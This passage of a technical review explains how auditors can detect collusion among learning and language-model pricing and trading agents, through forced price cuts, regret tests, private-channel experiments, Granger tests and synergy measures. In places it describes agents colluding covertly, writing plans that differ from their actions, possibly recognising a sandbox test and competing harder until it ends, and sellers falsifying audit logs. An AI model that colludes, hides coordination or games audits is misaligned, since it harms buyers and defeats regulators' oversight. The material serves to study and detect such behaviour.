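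There is some evidence that sellers using newer learning methods do punish undercutting. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the Q-learners' tables with neural networks that can choose any price in a range. In 36 per cent of his tests, the sellers kept prices high and punished one-round deviations enough to make them unprofitable. They learned to do this in about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years if prices change hourly, compared with about a million rounds for the Q-learners. Where punishment was too weak, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a per cent. These one-round tests don't show whether a longer deviation would be profitable.

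If a rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable, buyers pay more whether the rival learned the response as a threat or acquired it by accident. Tran and Yu therefore count any such response as enforcement. But the cause matters to an auditor choosing a remedy, because replacing one seller's agent might end high prices that depend on a particular pair of agents, but might have no effect if the agents punish any rival that undercuts them.

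### The audit, step by step

Tran and Yu turned the experiment into an audit that also works for language models, whose answers vary by chance. It has five steps:

1. Pause a running market and copy it, including each agent's history, notes and random seeds.
2. In one copy, replace one seller's price with a price 10 per cent lower for a single round. Leave the other copy alone.
3. Let both copies run for several more rounds.
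4. Divide the difference between the rival's prices in the two copies, one round after the cut, by the size of the cut.
5. Compare this response with that of a seller that merely maximises current profit, and add up whether the cut paid.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the auditor forces one down to 1.63 in one of two copies of the market. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of that copy but 1.81 in the untouched one, it has matched the whole cut, and the response is 0.18 / 0.18 = 1. If the rival stays at 1.81 in both, the response is 0.

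Even a seller that only maximised current profit would lower its price when a rival did. It would charge about 1.62 against a rival at 1.81 and about 1.54 against a rival at 1.63. The difference is just under 0.08, which gives a response of 0.43, so only a response clearly above 0.43 suggests punishment.

The market's formula shows why the auditor also has to calculate the profit. In the round of the cut, the undercutter earns 0.367 instead of 0.328. It then returns to 1.81. The table gives the total effect if the rival responds for one round only, with next-round profits weighted at 0.95:

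| Rival's next price | Response | Undercutter's next profit | Total effect | As a share of one round's Nash profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0 | 0.328 | +0.039 | +0.18 |
| 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.286 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 1.63 | 1 | 0.230 | −0.054 | −0.24 |

The price cut just breaks even against a seller that only maximises current profit. An auditor who checked only whether the cut was profitable could easily mistake ordinary competition for punishment, so the auditor also has to consider the size of the response.

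Copying the random seeds keeps chance differences between the copies small. The earlier comparison of identical copies showed that this works well for models on the auditor's own servers and less well for hosted ones. The extra noise makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them.

### Controls

To check that the audit can detect punishment, Tran and Yu tested it on agents they knew would punish. They told Qwen3-8B sellers to hold the cartel price and to answer a cut with the Nash price. After one seller was forced to cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival lowered its own by 0.45 to 1.47, about 1.72 times the forced cut, and the forced cut lost money. The check failed in a simulated share market where traders could see only the total of everyone's orders. Random orders kept triggering the punishment rule, so a real deviation made no measurable difference. When agents can't see each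 other's actions clearly, a finding of "no punishment" is therefore weak evidence that they don't punish.

Placebos are agents that have no reason to punish, such as a trader alone in the market or a seller told to ignore future profits. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced one generator in their electricity market to bid for immediate profit for several rounds. In two of the three cases they tested, other generators cut their bids, which hurt the deviator, and later restored them. In one of those two cases, only two of the three rivals took part. The retrained, short-sighted agents described earlier served as a similar control. They did not respond this way, which makes it more likely that the original responses were punishment.

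An auditor can detect agents that follow a fixed rule by multiplying every cost, price and buyer's valuation by ten. Sellers that respond to the market should then multiply their prices by ten too, and the index should stay the same. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against copies of itself until it charged its cost plus 0.50 in almost every round. The Nash markup was 0.47, so the model looked like a competitive seller, with an index of 0.06. When they multiplied everything by ten, the Nash markup became 4.73, but the agent still added 0.50, and its index fell to −0.94.

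### Two pairs with the same profits

The most informative comparison is between two agents that Tran and Yu trained from this same small model against different scripted rivals. One rival played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last price. The agent facing it learned to keep its price high, because the rival would match any cut a round later. The other rival charged the cartel price but cheated in about half of the rounds, cutting its price by 10 to 25 per cent. The second agent could have stopped the cheating for ten rounds by starting a costly price war, but it learned only to match the cuts.

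They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself:

| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price, both sellers | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit, relative to Nash | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Undercutter's gain over nine rounds, in Nash profits | +0.39 | −0.18 |

A screen based on prices or profits would not distinguish these pairs. But when a seller in the tit-for-tat pair undercut its partner, the partner did not retaliate, because it had learned only to avoid punishment. In the cheater-trained pair, the partner matched the cut, and the lower prices mostly persisted. When the researchers put one agent of each kind in the same market, both again charged 2.00. The agent trained against tit-for-tat lost 0.49 by undercutting, while the cheater-trained agent gained 0.40, which showed that the cheater-trained agent was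 enforcing the price.

This enforcement was unreliable. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheater nine times, and only four of the resulting pairs enforced high prices, two of them narrowly. Three pairs kept prices high and matched the cut, but undercutting was still profitable because the copies alternated each round as the cheaper seller. Prices in the remaining two pairs fell to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

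Small cuts also went effectively unpunished. In the enforcing pair in the table, cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even though the rival matched them, while a cut of 20 per cent lost money. The small cuts were profitable because the pair's price of 2.00 is above the cartel price of 1.92, so both sellers earn more when they lower it slightly.

### What prompted models did and wrote

Most firms that use language models as agents will prompt them instead of training them. Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing market, and only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. Its average response to a 10 per cent cut was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller maximising current profit. But it reached stable, cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit, 1.14 times the Nash profit, wasn't clearly above the competitive level.

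GPT-5.2 had written in one of its planning files that it should "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". To test whether this text determined its behaviour, the researchers rebuilt one of the cartel-like sessions with the same files and price history, but changed the objective to maximising the current round's profit. The agent read the same plan but no longer followed it, and its response fell from about 1 to 0.40, close to the 0.43 expected without punishment.

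Other models showed the opposite mismatch between words and actions. As the earlier figures showed, some open-weight models wrote of price wars but never retaliated. In the share market, Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other messages. About 80 per cent of the relevant messages proposed acting together, as in "Let's coordinate on buying." None threatened the other trader, and no trader responded when the researchers forced its partner to deviate. An auditor searching the messages would have found many signs of a conspiracy, although no trader was enforcing one.

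### How one trading rule can look competitive or collusive

Traders in that share market collude by trading less than they would if they competed, like the two investors in the earlier example. The competitive amount depends on the market's depth, s, which measures how much random trading there is. In a deeper market, a large order moves the price less, so competing traders buy more. With two informed traders, each orders 0.71 × s shares per unit of the asset's value under competition and 0.53 × s in a cartel.

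Now suppose each trader orders b shares per unit of value at any depth. Tran and Yu show that for I such traders the collusion index, here computed from their orders, is

index = 2I / (I − 1) × (1 − √I × b / s)

For two traders this becomes 4 × (1 − 1.41 × b / s). They tried b = 0.88, which is close to how two Qwen3-8B traders behaved:

| Depth, s | Competitive order | Cartel order | Rule's order | Index from the formula | Index measured for Qwen3-8B |
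|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.88 | −6.0 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.88 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.88 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

In the thin market these traders seem to compete far too hard, and in the deep market they seem to hold back even more than a cartel would. The formula gives 0 at a depth of about 1.24 and 1 at about 1.66. An exchange that monitored this index could raise an alarm only because random trading had increased by a third.

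Forced deviations avoid this mistake. In 140 such tests of language-model traders with no instructions to punish, only two showed a significant response, about as many as expected by chance.

### Using the test on deployed agents

Every result so far comes from a simulation in which the researchers could copy all the agents. To do the same in a real market, an authority would need the model, instructions, memory and recent history of every competing firm's agent. Tran and Yu suggest a sandbox, a replica of the market, for agents that nobody can copy in place. A firm could also test its own agent there against a scripted rival that undercuts it. This test would show whether the agent retaliates, but not whether real rivals would.

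A sandbox has to resemble the real market closely, because small differences can change what an agent does. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained agents, 12 charged exactly that price in at least 90 per cent of rounds. Some agents also started a price war when a rival cut its price by 20 per cent in round 3, but merely matched a cut of the same size in round 51, apparently because their training sessions had lasted 16 rounds and the prompt displayed the round number.

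These agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a more capable agent might recognise a test from a restarted clock or unusually regular customers, and compete harder until the test ended. Neither Tran and Yu's experiment nor the others here tested for this. Starting the sandbox from a real market's recorded history would give the agent fewer clues. A designer who knows the test could also build an agent that ignores one-round price cuts and punishes only longer ones.

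A test with a single 10 per cent price cut can fail to reveal punishment even without such a designer. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training of four agents, all four learned to wage them, but three did so mainly in situations like those in training. In one pair, a 10 per cent cut from the usual price was profitable. But after the researchers had held both sellers at the cartel price for a while, a 20 per cent cut set off a price war that cost the undercutter almost four rounds of Nash profit. The auditor should therefore vary the size and length of the cut and the prices before it. Longer cuts also help the auditor avoid the opposite error of concluding that no deviation is profitable because a one-round cut isn't, an error that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso exposed.

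Without a copy or a sandbox, an auditor has to test by cutting prices in the live market, perhaps comparing it with similar markets where nobody intervenes. Suppose the rival's price normally changes by about 0.10 from day to day for unrelated reasons. The auditor would then need about eight separate cuts from 1.81 to 1.63 to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rival that fully matches the cut from one that maximises current profit. If the rival matches each cut for a day, the eight cuts together cost the seller making them about two days of Nash profit. A price war would cost far more. In the worst case Tran and Yu measured for these four agents, one 20 per cent cut cost the undercutter nearly nine rounds of Nash profit.

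Live price cuts can also change the agents being tested. Tran and Yu's agents learned to match a scripted rival's repeated cuts, so an authority that kept cutting prices could teach a learning agent the response it was testing for. The authority may do better to start by examining how rivals reacted to random price cuts that reinforcement-learning agents have already made, if the agents' decision records identify those cuts.

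## Auditing a single agent from its own log: the regret test

An auditor can also use the random price cuts in a learning agent's log to assess the agent itself. If the low prices earned more than the usual high price and the agent went back to the high price anyway, it was passing up profit. Hartline and colleagues built a test on this idea. The seller gives the regulator its prices, the probability with which its agent chose each one, and its sales. The seller does not have to disclose its code, and the regulator needs no data from rival sellers. Hartline and colleagues propose making the test a legal requirement for every seller that uses a pricing algorithm.

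### Calibrated regret

Calibrated regret is the extra profit a seller would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with the best alternative. For a seller with unit cost c, over T rounds, it is

calibrated regret = maximum over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ profit_t(σ(p_t)) − profit_t(p_t) ]

profit_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p)

Here p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, x_t(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p, and σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge 1.5 whenever you charged 1.9". To find the best rule, the auditor finds the single price that would have earned the most across all the rounds in which the seller charged 1.9, then does the same for every other price the seller used.

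The calculation keeps the rivals' prices unchanged. In the standard simulated market, a seller charging the cartel price of 1.92 could have earned 0.075 more per round by charging 1.66, so its regret is at least that much, about a third of the Nash profit. If both sellers charge the Nash price of 1.47, their regret is zero.

A seller charging 1.92 might object that if it had cut its price, its rival would have retaliated in the next round. The test excludes retaliation by design, because Hartline and colleagues regard holding back for fear of it as collusion. Two sellers that keep prices high would also fail this test even if neither would punish a cut, whereas they would pass a forced deviation test.

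The test allows prices to move together. The business-district hotels mentioned earlier have no regret if the higher weeknight price is each one's best choice. When no seller has calibrated regret, their prices form what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, in which each price is its seller's best choice given the information that the price reflects.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that regulators have to accept some of this correlation. They prove that in some games, a broad class of learning agents cannot eliminate calibrated regret without generating information that is valuable to the players. They conclude that rules requiring algorithms to be independent, including, in their view, the recent California and New York laws, hinder good learning. The proof establishes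 that such games exist, but it doesn't show that hotels or petrol stations are playing one, so it is a better argument against banning all correlation than against banning landlords from pooling their data.

### Why the best single price is too weak a benchmark

A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass a test based on this measure. In their small market, described at the start of this report, seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can now recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else the collusive price of 0.66, as does seller 2.

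Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. Charging every buyer the best single price, about 0.52, would have earned it 0.177, so its external regret is slightly below zero. To compute calibrated regret, the auditor can replace the price of 0.66 while keeping the price of 0.30. Replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised seller 1's profit by about 0.013 per buyer, so its calibrated regret is positive.

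A test for external regret can also miss high prices when no seller has private information. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that low external regret is compatible with arbitrarily high prices, although two common algorithms with low external regret settled at the Nash price in its simulations of a million rounds. Requiring low calibrated regret, the stricter measure, shouldn't burden sellers much, because a standard method converts any algorithm that eliminates external regret into one that eliminates calibrated regret (Hartline, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026).

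### When the regulator doesn't know the seller's cost

Suppose a seller always charges 1.9 and sells 0.4 units a round. At 1.5 it would sell 0.8. Whether it has any regret depends on its cost:

| Assumed cost | Profit at 1.9 | Profit at 1.5 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

If the seller's cost is 1.00, it forgoes 0.04 a round. If its cost is 1.10, both prices earn 0.32 and it forgoes nothing. The test uses the plausible cost that gives the lowest regret, so a regulator who can't rule out a cost of 1.10 can't fail this seller.

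In the standard market, where the true cost is 1.00, two sellers charging 1.70 would have no regret if their cost were 1.26. Two sellers charging the cartel price would have no regret only if their cost were 1.53. A regulator who knows the cost only to within 30 per cent could therefore detect a full cartel but not the sellers at 1.70, whose collusion index is 0.71.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem with Q-learning sellers in the small market described earlier. In most of 100 runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive ones. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. If the pass mark were 0.006, a regulator who knew the true cost would fail the seller, while one who thought the cost could be 0.30 would pass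 it.

The algorithm had been given its true cost but had arrived at a price that would suit a seller with higher costs. The proposed remedy is for the regulator to investigate what costs are reasonable in that market. A further proposal is to require outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter. These logs would help in the simulated case, where the cost was true, but not if a seller deliberately entered a false one.

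### Estimating sales at prices the seller rarely charges

The auditor can see what the seller sold at 1.9, but regret also depends on what the seller would have sold at 1.5. The auditor can estimate this only if the seller's agent occasionally charges 1.5 at random and logs the probability of doing so. The auditor then divides the sales in each of those rounds by that probability and adds up the results. If the agent charges 1.5 with a probability of 0.1 and sells 80 units at that price over 1,000 rounds, the estimate is 80 / 0.1 = 800 units, or 0.8 a round.

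A plain average of the rounds at 1.5 would give the same answer here, but it can mislead if the agent experiments more when demand is high:

| | Rounds | Probability of charging 1.5 | Rounds at 1.5 | Units sold at 1.5 | Units divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 500 | 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Quiet | 500 | 0.05 | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 125 | 115 | 800 |

The plain average is 115 / 125 = 0.92 units a round, which is too high because most of the experiments took place in busy rounds. The weighted estimate is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80, which is correct.

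A language-model agent that assigns a probability to each price, like some that Bichler and colleagues tested, already produces the log this method needs. If a model outputs a single price instead, the firm can add a program that replaces that price with a random one in a small share of rounds and records the probability of each price.

### How much data the test needs

The regulator chooses a target regret r. The test has to pass sellers whose true regret is at most r and fail those whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. Hartline and colleagues prove that it will do each with probability 1 − α if the log contains at least this many rounds:

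rounds = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P / r)² × (1/q + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, and q is the smallest probability with which the agent tries any price. Halving the target regret quadruples the number of rounds needed, and halving q when it is already small nearly quadruples it. Greater confidence adds relatively few rounds, because α appears only inside the logarithm.

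The formula requires about 44 million rounds for the seller choosing between 1.9 and 1.5, with a target of 0.02, a smallest probability of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. In the standard market, two sellers who both charge 1.70 each have a regret of only 0.017, so a regulator who wanted to fail them would need a target of about 0.008. With 15 prices up to 2, each tried at least 1 per cent of the time, that target requires 2.6 trillion rounds, or more than 80,000 years at one price a second.

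The formula requires so much data because it has to hold for any pattern of demand. If demand in the two-price example were steady and each round had one buyer, 20,000 rounds would reduce the standard error of the estimated regret to about 0.01, which is small enough to detect a regret of 0.04. But the proposed test adds a safety margin based on the same worst-case reasoning. In the 15-price example, the margin after a million rounds would be about 13, although no seller could earn more than 1 a round, so every seller would fail, however competitive. Hartline and colleagues left out the margin in the Q-learning simulation, which also lasted a million rounds, and compared the estimated regret directly with the pass mark. They acknowledge that the test needs a lot of data, and suggest it for online markets with very frequent transactions.

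Experiments also cost the seller money. If a seller at the Nash price of 1.47 charged 1.92 in 1 per cent of rounds, it would lose about 0.5 per cent of its profit. To try each of 15 prices at least 1 per cent of the time, it must choose at random in 15 per cent of rounds. A seller that experiments less loses less but needs far more rounds. Experiments also add to the seller's measured regret, so too many can make a competitive seller fail the test.

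### Letting sellers skip some prices

The original test required the agent to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. A shop that always charges 2.99 instead of 3.00, or never sells below cost, would have failed however well it competed. The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues drops this requirement. For any price the agent never tries, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the log, and the result is called pessimistic regret.

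The assumption relies on buyers not buying more when the price rises. Sales at an untried price then can't exceed sales at the next lower price the agent tried. If the agent tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

Suppose the seller with a cost of 1.00 tries only 1.5 and 1.9. It loses nothing by skipping 1.3, because even a sale to every buyer at that price would earn only 0.30. But it should not skip 1.7, because the auditor would assume sales of 0.8 units there, as at 1.5, and therefore a profit of 0.56, far more than the 0.36 the seller earns at 1.9. If true sales at 1.7 were 0.5 units, the profit would be only 0.35, and the seller would have no reason to regret skipping that price. Sellers can therefore skip prices that are obviously bad, but they must still try those that might have been better.

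The refinement also lets the auditor estimate the probabilities from the posted prices if the seller's agent changes its behaviour slowly. This helps when the seller has no record of the probabilities, but Hartline and colleagues do not yet have a test for whether an agent changes slowly enough.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can be high even when one seller has no calibrated regret and the other never reacts to its rival. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers take the cheaper of two identical goods at any price up to £1. Seller B charges 40p in a random half of the rounds and £1 in the rest, whatever seller A does. Seller A, which uses a learning algorithm, could undercut B in every round by charging 39p. But it earns more by charging 99p and selling only when B charges £1,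 which brings in an average of 49.5p a round.

Buyers pay about 70p on average, although competition would have driven the price almost to zero. B earns 20p a round. It could earn slightly more by raising its lower price to 45p, but it couldn't gain for long by undercutting A, because if it charged 98p every time, A would learn to charge 97p and B would sell nothing. Neither seller has threatened the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices like these arise with any learning algorithm that eliminates external regret, as long as the other seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They also find cases where neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm.

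Hartline and colleagues reply that the regret test would still catch B. Against A's actual price of 99p, B could have earned 98p a round instead of 20p, so its regret is 78p a round. They are right, but a regulator would then have to test every seller in the market. In this example B fails the test and A passes, although A earns more than twice as much as B from the high prices.

Whether the test separates honest sellers from colluding ones also depends on how noisy the honest ones are. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues, partly by conjecture, that a test lenient enough to pass honest but noisy bidders may also pass coordinated ones.

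### Honest sellers that fail, and false or unsuitable logs

A seller can also have high regret because its agent is bad at setting prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* attributes to Hartline the view that some high prices result from one firm's uncompetitive behaviour rather than collusion. Hartline and colleagues would still have such a seller fail the test, because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has no sensible business reason to use a bad one.

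That is harsh on agents that are still learning. In the market for identical goods that Bichler and colleagues studied, algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. A shop that changes its price ten times a day would take about 27 years to reach 100,000 rounds. The language-model sellers in that study raise the opposite concern. They may turn down a profitable price cut because they expect their rival to lower its prices later, and the regret test would count that lost profit against them.

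A dishonest seller could falsify the log. Suppose its agent charges 1.5 with a probability of 0.05 but records the probability as 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds it would sell about 40 units at that price, and the auditor would estimate sales of 0.4 a round instead of the true 0.8, which would make the seller's regret disappear. The auditor could detect this by counting, because the log would contain about 50 rounds at 1.5 where the recorded probability implies about 100. Counting wouldn't help if the seller used the right number of low prices but saved them for quiet periods. Preventing that would require the seller to commit to its random draws in advance, for example by depositing a hash of the seed with the regulator.

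The test can tolerate fast-changing demand, because the weights use the probabilities from each round and the proofs allow demand to change in any way. However, it assumes one fixed cost. For a petrol station whose wholesale cost changes every week, the auditor would have to adjust for the changes or test each period separately, with less data for each test.

The method also includes only the profit from the current round. If a new shop charges little at first to win regular customers, the test could count the low price as a mistake, even though the shop recovers the money later.

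### Regret in teams of language-model agents

Researchers have also used regret to look for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language-model agents a shared task, such as transferring patients between hospital departments, assigning software jobs or scheduling meetings. The agents discussed the task, then each chose an action. Because the researchers had written the scoring rule, they could calculate the best possible result and how much each agent's choices had contributed.

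An agent's regret is the amount by which its own score would have risen if it alone had chosen its best action. The test for collusion between two agents uses their "coalition advantage", which is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. If the pair averages 0.05 and the others 0.20, the coalition advantage is 0.15. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

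In the main experiment, two agents got a private channel that the others couldn't read. The researchers compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel, using 19 models:

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's combined score | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

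Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the private channel made no difference, about half of the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. The effect of the explicit instruction is much clearer, because a count of 15 or more would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers concede that a private channel gives the pair an extra way to communicate, so some of its advantage may come from better teamwork rather than secrecy.

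The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, those that wrote more suspicious messages did not gain a larger advantage. An auditor who relied on the messages alone would have accused some harmless pairs and missed some that gained at the other agents' expense.

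A pair's success depended on its role in the team. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

In a market, high regret is suspicious because the seller has passed up its own profit, whereas in *Colosseum* a pair is suspicious if its regret is low compared with that of its teammates. The *Colosseum* researchers also knew the scoring rule and which two agents might be colluding, and each task involved only one round of actions. A market regulator has to estimate demand and costs from thousands of rounds, and usually doesn't know which sellers to suspect.

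## Detecting coordination across many agents

In *Colosseum*, the researchers knew which two agents to watch, but an exchange or online marketplace may host thousands and has to work out which ones depend on one another. Auditing each agent separately isn't enough. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that agents can each pass an individual audit and still make the whole market fragile, because their strategies respond to the same factors.

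### Three reasons for acting alike

Suppose market makers A and B both widen the gap between their buying and selling quotes from 2 cents to 4 at about 10:00. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | A's agent writes "4 cents from 10:00" in a file that B's agent reads | B's agent read the file before changing its quote, and stays at 2 cents in a replay without the file |
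| Response | B's agent sees A's new quote and matches it | B's agent moves only after A's quote reaches it, and stays at 2 cents in a replay where A's quote doesn't change |
| Common cause | Both agents use the same model and read that a bank has failed | In a replay, each agent widens its gap when it sees the headline, whatever the other does, and not otherwise |

The first two are interaction, and the third is common-cause alignment. The common cause can also be in how the agents learn, like the bias that led Dou and colleagues' trading agents to hold back. Explanations can overlap. For example, B's agent might widen its gap to 3 cents because of the headline and to 4 because A did.

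Since the replays require both firms' decision records, an auditor would normally start with statistics computed from orders and prices.

### Correlation after removing common factors

In the earlier petrol-station example, subtracting the wholesale cost removed all the correlation between two stations' prices. The auditor can use the same method for trading agents, with equations that estimate each agent's orders from the news, recent price changes and other shared inputs. Any correlation between the parts of the orders that the equations don't explain could come from interaction between the agents or from a common cause missing from the equations.

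Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, showed the second possibility. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. The models did not interact. The researchers removed each model's reaction to the price gap and correlated what was left between models. Their figures imply an average correlation of nearly 0.5. More capable models were more alike, but models from the same company were not significantly more alike than those from different companies.

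A fuller equation would probably remove some of this correlation, because the remainders still included the models' shared reactions to trends and analysts' views. The link with capability is also less certain than its p-values of about 0.001 suggest, since the 21 pairs came from only seven models. But an auditor who made the same calculation on real orders could easily have accused seven independent agents of coordinating.

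Adding more agents doesn't dilute alignment of this kind. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. If 100 agents' remainders were independent, the variance of their average would be about 0.0002, but with the measured correlation it stays near 0.010 however many agents join. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent in a simulated market the same false commentary, which claimed that the share was worth much less than the agents' information indicated. In markets made up entirely of language-model agents, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. With neutral commentary, the same models had kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did.

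*Penalize the Common Trade* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of overlapping trades in a simple model. Ten funds receive the same signal, and each invests 0.476 units, although 0.333 each would be best for the ten together. Each fund accounts for how its orders worsen its own price but ignores the losses they cause the other nine.

The correlation between firms' positions on ordinary days may also be a poor guide to their risk of joint losses in a stressed market. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated several firms that trained agents on similar data towards similar goals. The correlation between their positions was roughly the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of joint losses rose from 39 to 79 per cent. Auditors should therefore examine stressed periods separately, and look at losses as well as positions.

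### Granger causality

A correlation doesn't show which agent moved first. Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, tests whether one agent's past actions help to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts. The auditor fits two equations:

B's next action = fixed amount + a × B's last action + remainder

B's next action = fixed amount + a × B's last action + b × A's last action + remainder

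A "Granger-causes" B if past values of A and B together predict B significantly better than past values of B alone. Lee and Park used this kind of test to compare agents' stated reasons with their prices.

Despite its name, the test can find a link between agents that have no effect on each other. Suppose A and B both buy on good news and sell on bad news. A reacts after one second and B after two:

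| Second | News | A's trade | B's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | None | None |
| 2 | Bad | Buy | None |
| 3 | Bad | Sell | Buy |
| 4 | Good | Sell | Sell |
| 5 | Good | Buy | Sell |
| 6 | Bad | Buy | Buy |
| 7 | None | Sell | Buy |

From second 3 onwards, B does what A did one second earlier. An auditor who couldn't see the news would conclude that B was copying A. Adding the news to both equations normally solves the problem, but only if the auditor knows which news the agents read and when it reached them. Even that wouldn't be enough here, because A follows the news so exactly that "B is copying A" and "B is reacting to the news itself" both fit the table perfectly.

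To tell whether B is copying A or following the news, the auditor needs occasions when A trades against the news. If A's agent sometimes buys at random after bad news, B will buy one second later when it is copying A and sell when it is following the news. A reinforcement-learning agent's logged experiments are therefore useful here as well.

Granger tests can also miss real interaction. If the observations are too far apart, neither agent seems to move first, as in the earlier example where shops' prices were checked every 15 minutes. They also detect nothing when prices never change, as in a stable cartel.

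### What a group predicts beyond its members

Comparing agents two at a time can miss some kinds of dependence. Suppose sellers A and B each independently choose a high or low price at random, with equal probability. In the next round, seller C charges a high price if A's and B's prices differed and a low price if they matched. Knowing only one of their prices doesn't help predict C's price, but knowing both is enough to predict it perfectly.

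Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose neither agent A's price nor agent B's price alone provides any information about agent C's next price, but together they provide 1 bit. Information that is available only from the combination is called synergy. If all three agents instead followed the same headline, A's price might provide 1 bit about C's price and B's price might provide the same bit, which is called redundancy.

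Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number, and their total has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or learn the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 300 and all ten guess 50, the total is 500, and if all then drop to 25, it is 250. Agents that adjust identically keep overshooting, so the group does better if some change their guesses and others don't.

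One of the measures of synergy was

score = I(group's error now; group's next error) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; group's next error)

where I is mutual information. A positive score means that the group's total predicts the next total better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. But agents that all provide the same information lower the score, because the sum counts that information once for each agent. A group can therefore score below zero even if it has some synergy. A second measure tested how well two agents' guesses jointly predicted both of their next guesses, and a third used groups of three to predict the group's error.

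These estimates tend to be too high when there is little data. Even if each guess is recorded only as high or low, ten agents have 1,024 possible combinations, far more than a short game can sample. Riedl therefore used pairs and groups of three, corrected for the bias, and compared the real games with two kinds of altered data. Reassigning guesses among agents removed any lasting roles. Shifting the agents' records in time preserved each agent's own pattern but broke the alignment between agents.

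The main experiment ran 600 games with GPT-4.1 agents. In a third of the groups, the agents received plain instructions. In another third, each agent was also given a personality, and in the rest, the agents had personalities and were also told to think about what the other agents might do. Both the group score and the pair measure were above zero in all three conditions, which is evidence of some synergy. But the guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only in the third condition. Even there, a third agent added almost no predictive information to the best pair, so a search of pairs would probably have found most of that coordination. The instructions did not significantly change how often groups found the target.

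The results for single groups were much weaker. Only about 3.5 per cent of games had a p-value below 0.05 on the group score, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The combined p-value was still below 10⁻¹⁶, presumably because many games deviated slightly from chance in the same direction. An auditor could use a method like this to show that coordination exists somewhere in a large collection of groups, but not to identify which group to investigate.

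The agents in this study shared one goal and did not operate in a market with prices, profits or competitors. An auditor who adapted the time-shifting method to an exchange would also have to account for news. Shifting one trader's record by a day breaks any interaction with other traders, but it also separates their reactions to the same headline, so both interaction and shared reactions to news would stand out against the shifted data. To isolate interaction, the auditor would have to swap records only between days with similar news.

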